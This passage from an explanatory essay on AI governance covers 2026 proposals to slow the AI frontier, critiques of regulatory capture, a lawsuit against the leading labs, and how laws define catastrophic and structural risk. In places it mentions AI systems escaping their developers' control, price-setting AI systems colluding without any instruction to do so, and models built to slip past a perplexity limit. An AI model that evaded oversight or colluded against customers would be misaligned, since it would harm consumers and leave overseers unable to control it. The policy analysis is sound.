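When a leader slows down, its followers may also slow down, even if they don't choose to. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and may steal American methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, therefore expect that a slower American frontier would slow China too. This weakens the usual argument that a country that holds back loses its lead to a rival.

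### Proposals to slow everyone down

Most of the people who called for a slower pace in 2026 wanted rules that would apply to all the leading companies. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and some of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

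In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei explained that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he now thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

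The November essay turned this into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

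Amodei wanted the waiting period to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model, as an experiment. The blogger Manton Reece quoted the commitment in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) and thought even 14 days would limit the runaway loop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) instead compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour.

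Lifland estimated that a 60 to 90 day wait, applied to every improvement in models from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays were about two and four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

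Even a rule that every company obeyed would fall well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China. Collective action keeps companies from being undercut, but they still have to agree to do enough.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods improved. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Reece said that Amodei worried more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worried more about how much smarter than people it becomes.

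Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten is roughly equivalent to picking the next piece of text from ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so developers would agree not to go below a certain number until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

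Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought the proposal would help, but less than others. A developer could cheat by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would seem weaker than it was. Pachocki himself had acknowledged that the measure is difficult to compare across companies and misses progress made after pretraining.

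### Who benefits from a slowdown?

Many people distrust these proposals because they come from the companies that the rules would govern. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows all companies equally would tend to preserve the leader's position, so it is reasonable to be suspicious when the leader supports one.

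Companies that agree to hold back a product usually break competition law, because such agreements have often been a way to overcharge customers. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Other critics fear that capture will happen even if the companies are sincere. Under one popular plan, a developer must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies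 might continue as before with official approval.

Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit well with the charge of regulatory capture. An industry seeking protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that follow the federal rules from lawsuits. Amodei opposed both. He wanted states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and wrote that companies should pay for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they complied with the legislation. The charge therefore seems stronger against an antitrust exemption than against this plan, though Congress could keep the parts companies like and drop the others.

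Amodei also wrote that liability alone would not be enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agreed, because the incentives are misaligned. Their position combines both sides of the 2023 exchange, since regulation changes the pressure on every company and liability still lets a court find one of them at fault.

### A lawsuit against the companies

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

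Those warnings matter because they show what the leaders knew. In September Amodei wrote that building AI "too fast is reckless". He was explaining why Anthropic sought a middle way, not admitting wrongdoing, and the lawsuit doesn't depend on proving recklessness. But an executive who has publicly described a danger will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. If courts give such statements much weight, companies may say less about risk. The rule against wilful blindness would only partly solve this, because it punishes people who avoid finding out, not people who find out and keep quiet.

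The lawsuit blames particular companies, but it seeks a collective remedy. If a court stopped all five, none would need to worry that the others were getting ahead. But developers outside the court's reach, including those in China, could continue.

### Is the race inevitable?

A structural explanation may also discourage people from trying to change anything. If competition forces every company to hurry, campaigning against one of them can seem pointless, and a company can describe its decision to race as unavoidable.

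Karpf accepted much of this reasoning but rejected the conclusion, writing that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He thinks new technologies tend to develop toward profitable uses, but that regulation helps determine which uses are profitable. Incentives can be strong even when voters and legislators created them.

Believing that the race is inevitable can also help make it so. Each company's choice can depend on what it expects its rivals to do, so executives who keep saying that nobody can stop give those rivals a reason to keep racing.

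Dafoe responded to the criticism in 2025, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He described the objection that people who talk as if advanced AI were certain to arrive, in a certain form, deprive citizens of agency. But he thought that giving campaigners a naive idea of what they could achieve did not help them. When people push society in one direction, it sometimes pushes back equally hard, and sometimes less or more. He wanted people to put their effort where it would have a lasting effect, not where the structure would cancel it out.

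Dafoe considered the timing of discoveries hard to change. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful. If nobody had thought of it by then, he argued, some doctoral student with a cheap computer soon would have. On this view, a campaign to stop one laboratory from making a discovery would probably gain little time. He saw more promise in international governance, better tests for dangerous abilities, and AI systems that are good at cooperating.

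This is sensible advice, but it is hard to know in advance which parts of the structure can be changed. It is also convenient for people at the competing companies, who can use it to justify carrying on wherever change looks difficult. The prospects for change can also shift quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause because it expected its rivals to continue. By the end of November its chief executive had delayed a training run and was asking Congress for a speed limit, and the leaders of OpenAI were proposing limits of their own.

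## What did the structural view change in research and in policy?

By 2022, AI governance researchers were using "accident, misuse and structural risks" as a standard list. The list had much less effect on governments. The laws American states passed in 2025 deal with harm from one model in one incident, and the main international report on AI safety has a third category that only partly overlaps with the structural one.

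### Teaching and citation

Many newcomers to AI safety learned the scheme from a reading course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. In the version Richard Ngo compiled, which ran before 2023 (*AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*), participants discussed the question "How worried are you about misuse vs structural vs accident risk?" They had learned the terms from Dafoe's 2020 essay, a core reading that week, rather than from the Lawfare article.

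The scheme had a small place in the course, coming up in the seventh of eight weeks alongside careers and the mathematical theory of AI agents. Most of the earlier weeks were about why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals and how to train them better, and a parallel course covered governance in more depth. Ngo also disliked "accident", one of the scheme's three terms, and rarely used it, because an AI system misbehaving "deliberately" is quite different from an ordinary accident. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan later dealt with this problem by dividing accidents into misalignment and mistakes.

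Other teachers present much of the same idea without the word "structural". The core readings for MIT's *Week 4*, part of another introductory course, include a 2023 overview from the Center for AI Safety that sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. "AI races" covers competition between companies and between armies, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by the effect of structure on AI.

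Legal scholars also adopted the scheme. In the introduction to *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), the first detailed analysis of a central provision in the EU's draft AI law, Jonas Schuett wrote that AI can cause accident, misuse and structural risks. In footnotes, he cited the paper by Amodei and colleagues for accidents, the report by Brundage and colleagues for misuse, and the Lawfare article for structural risks. Within four years, the Lawfare article had become the usual reference for structural risks, alongside the two works it set out to complement.

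But Article 9, the provision that Schuett analysed, covers few structural risks. It requires the provider of each high-risk AI system to find and reduce the risks of that system. In the final law, it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. A hiring program that rejects women falls under this rule. But if every large employer uses similar programs, so that an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all, a single provider can do little to fix the problem.

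These citations also come from a fairly small group of researchers. Schuett and Sam Clarke both worked at GovAI, Dafoe's former centre. The citations show that the scheme became standard among specialists in AI governance, but not that it spread far beyond them.

### What researchers believed in 2020

In August 2020, eighteen months after the Lawfare article, Clarke, Schuett and a third colleague asked researchers in AI safety and governance which catastrophes they thought most likely. As Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, they invited 135 people and received 75 replies. Respondents were to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate how likely it was that each of these scenarios had happened:

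- **"Superintelligence".** A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking systems.** This is the second scenario in Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*.
- **Easily measured goals.** This is Christiano's first scenario.
- **War.** People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI.
- **Misuse.** Someone intentionally uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

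The median estimate for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Respondents therefore gave war, the scenario closest to the structural argument, about the same probability as "Superintelligence", which researchers had examined far more closely. Since their first year in the field, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence".

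The survey is only weak evidence of an apparent shift towards the structural view. The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 per cent or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Clarke and colleagues also said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and they published only a shortened version of the results.

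The 69 per cent is easy to misread because probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so hearing about new scenarios tends to lower the estimates for old ones. If a researcher knows of two scenarios and thinks them equally likely, she gives each 50 per cent. If she then learns of three more that seem just as likely, each of the five gets 20 per cent, although she has found nothing wrong with the original two. Clarke and colleagues similarly noted that respondents might have come to think that other catastrophes would happen first.

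The survey can't show that the 2019 article changed anyone's mind. Nobody had asked the same questions before the article appeared, and the respondents had entered the field in different years. Christiano's essay came out at almost the same time and could have had the same effect. The survey referred respondents to Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for the war scenario, and some of them worked at the Oxford institute where he was based, so they could have learned about structural dangers from him directly.

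The survey also covered how a catastrophe would happen, but not what would drive it. A reader used the medians to estimate the importance of work on cooperation relative to work on alignment. Clarke replied that this was unreasonable, partly because the scenarios overlap and some improvements in cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. If that is right, the structural view matters more than the figure for war suggests, because competition can contribute to every scenario on the list.

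### Two successors in 2025

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, applied the argument to AI systems instead of people. It argues that AI systems that are safe on their own may not be safe together. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems may cooperate when people don't want them to. Suppose two shops each let an AI system set their prices. If the systems learn that neither gains by undercutting the other, customers pay more, even though no manager proposed fixing prices and each system does what its owner asked.

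Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned with how governments, companies and engineers respond to incentives. A price-setting system can respond to incentives too, and thousands of such systems may interact faster than anyone can follow, which makes the problem harder. But developers can choose how their AI systems treat other systems, and researchers can test groups of them before release, which people can't do with rival governments.

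*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems can do most of the work, collect the revenue and fight the wars, the government can ignore its citizens, much as some rulers with large oil revenues already do. People might still have votes and legal rights but find it harder to defend them.

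This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. The idea fits the single-actor test well, since a company that keeps its human staff would probably lose business to one that doesn't. Krueger, who argued in 2023 that most existential risk from AI is structural, co-wrote the paper.

*Gradual Disempowerment* differs from the 2019 scheme mainly in the role it gives competition. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, competition pushes people into risky choices. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, it speeds up disempowerment, but the deeper problem is that people lose the bargaining power that made institutions take notice of them. Ending the race would therefore not be enough if AI went on replacing people. The paper makes an argument about the future rather than reporting measurements, and its conclusion depends on how completely AI replaces human labour and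 whether people use their political power while they still have it.

### Why Google DeepMind left structural risks out

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues listed four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks. The plan addresses only the first two. They left out mistakes because they thought severe harm from them was much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and ordinary safety engineering could reduce it further. They left out structural risks because these seemed too hard to address in one plan.

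Shah and colleagues called structural risks a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach, and thought no single technical solution was likely to work for all or most of them. Developers are also badly placed to deal with these risks, because the remedy is often a new norm or institution. People may also disagree about what counts as a solution. Engineers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but whether AI companions harm friendship and how much inequality is too much are partly political questions.

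They did think their technical work would help indirectly. If developers can reliably train a model to follow a vague instruction, a government can regulate with vague instructions. For example, a government might require models not to mislead voters, without listing every misleading statement in advance.

In the plan's second description of structural risks, which cites the Lawfare article, Shah and colleagues present them as harms that nobody intends and whose causes develop slowly enough that there is, in principle, "plenty of time to counteract" them. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, a loss of trust in information, and the gradual handover of political and economic responsibilities to AI.

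The 2019 examples are quite different. Better sensors may take years to weaken deterrence, but the crisis that follows could leave leaders only minutes to respond. A race between companies can also move faster than the institutions that might slow it. Competitive pressure, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered central, appears in other parts of the plan. Shah and colleagues wrote that it could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the danger of a severe mistake, and they wanted the industry to agree on standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

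Dafoe co-wrote the plan, so it probably doesn't reject the structural view. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had argued that one company can do little about structural risks alone, which is a good reason for its engineers to work on something else. But every other developer has the same reason, and if they all leave structural risks to somebody else, the work falls to governments and international bodies.

### Systemic risk in the International AI Safety Report

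The closest thing to an official international view is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two are close to misuse and accidents, and the third resembles structural risk but is not the same thing.

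Systemic risk and structural risk are different ideas. Bengio and colleagues defined systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. They discussed two, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also gave job losses as an example, but much of the evidence on autonomy concerns effects that could occur without rivalry. In one study, clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI a few months after they had begun using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took more effort.

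A harm can also be structural without being systemic in this sense. A single military AI system could start a crisis by making a rival fear for its own submarines, even if hardly anyone else used AI. Neither chapter on systemic risks is about nuclear deterrence.

Bengio and colleagues discussed how competition affects developers in the chapter on managing risk. They wrote that companies that invest heavily in safety may fall behind those that don't, that many harms fall on third parties, and that governments face a similar trade-off with one another. They called these market failures. This is almost exactly the 2019 argument about how structure affects AI, but they presented it as a difficulty in managing risks, not as a risk itself.

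That choice avoids double counting, because a race to release models is dangerous mainly through the accidents and misuse it leads to. But a minister who reads only the list of risks will not find the race there. The choice was probably not made out of ignorance, since Dafoe, Whittlestone, Maas and Garfinkel informally reviewed the report, and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* were in its writing group. The report mentions that many small losses of autonomy could add up to a wider social failure, but calls this highly speculative.

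### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, is about "catastrophic risk". According to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory (*California SB 53*, 2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things, which Latham & Watkins (*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*), a law firm, lists:

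- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment changed the wording to specify a single incident, according to the law firm Cooley (*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). This change moved the law further from the structural view.

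The words "single incident" exclude harm that is spread across many incidents. If 100 hospitals rely on the same model and it contributes to one death in each of them every year, that is 100 deaths a year, twice the threshold, but no incident kills more than one person. The three kinds of conduct probably exclude some ordinary accidents too. If a model gives an electricity company bad advice and the blackout kills 60 people, the model has not helped to make a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. Goodwin (*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025) notes that the definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. That exclusion would cover most of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared from American military AI.

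The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently from Bengio and colleagues. In the Act, it means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could have large effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is much broader than the American definition because it doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. The EU's Code of Practice (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is narrower in practice. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, but each company assesses its own models.

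The table applies these definitions to five cases. The verdicts are interpretations of the wording and not rulings by a court.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a frontier model to make a pathogen that kills 1,000 people | Malicious use | Covered | Covered |
| A developer in a hurry releases a model that escapes control, and 60 people die | Malfunction | Covered | Covered |
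| One model contributes to a single death in each of 100 hospitals | Malfunction | Not covered | Possibly covered |
| Thousands of employers replace their staff with many companies' models | Systemic risk | Not covered | Doubtful, since no one model is responsible |
| Military sensors make a government fear for its nuclear weapons, and a crisis escalates | No clear category | Not covered | Not covered, since the Act exempts military AI |

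None of these laws deals well with harm that no single model or developer causes. They cover an accident or act of misuse that has structural causes, as with the hurried developer, but they don't require the company to report the hurry itself as a risk.

A law can change the structure in which companies compete even if its definitions leave out structural risk. New York requires all large frontier developers to publish safety protocols, so a careful company no longer has to worry that its rivals publish nothing. Published protocols may also make it easier for companies to see how careful the others are. In the earlier illustration with two labs, a lab became safer when it could see and believe its rival's commitment. But publishing a protocol is a much weaker commitment than promising complete safety, and one company's undemanding protocol might encourage others to write similar ones.

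### Social scientists and shared institutions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for more social scientists and historians in AI policy. The number now working on AI is hard to estimate, but the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives a rough idea of who advises governments. Its 24 senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political scientist Helen Margetts, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and several specialists in law and policy. Most of the others are computer scientists, and none is a historian. A group chosen mainly to explain war, segregation or climate change would look quite different.

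The report is a kind of shared institution that did not exist in 2019. More than 100 experts contributed, and 32 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on AI. The report and the UN panel help with one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions for an effective agreement, that the parties define the problem in roughly the same way.

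They do little for the other conditions. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations. It does not set limits, check whether anyone has exceeded them or punish those who do. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2 per cent from China, so an agreement on the most advanced models would achieve little without both countries.

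Companies have moved faster than governments. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures are still voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence of how well they work over the long term. In 2026, company leaders proposed limits on the pace of development. These are still proposals, but they would come closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended because they would bind every leading company at once.
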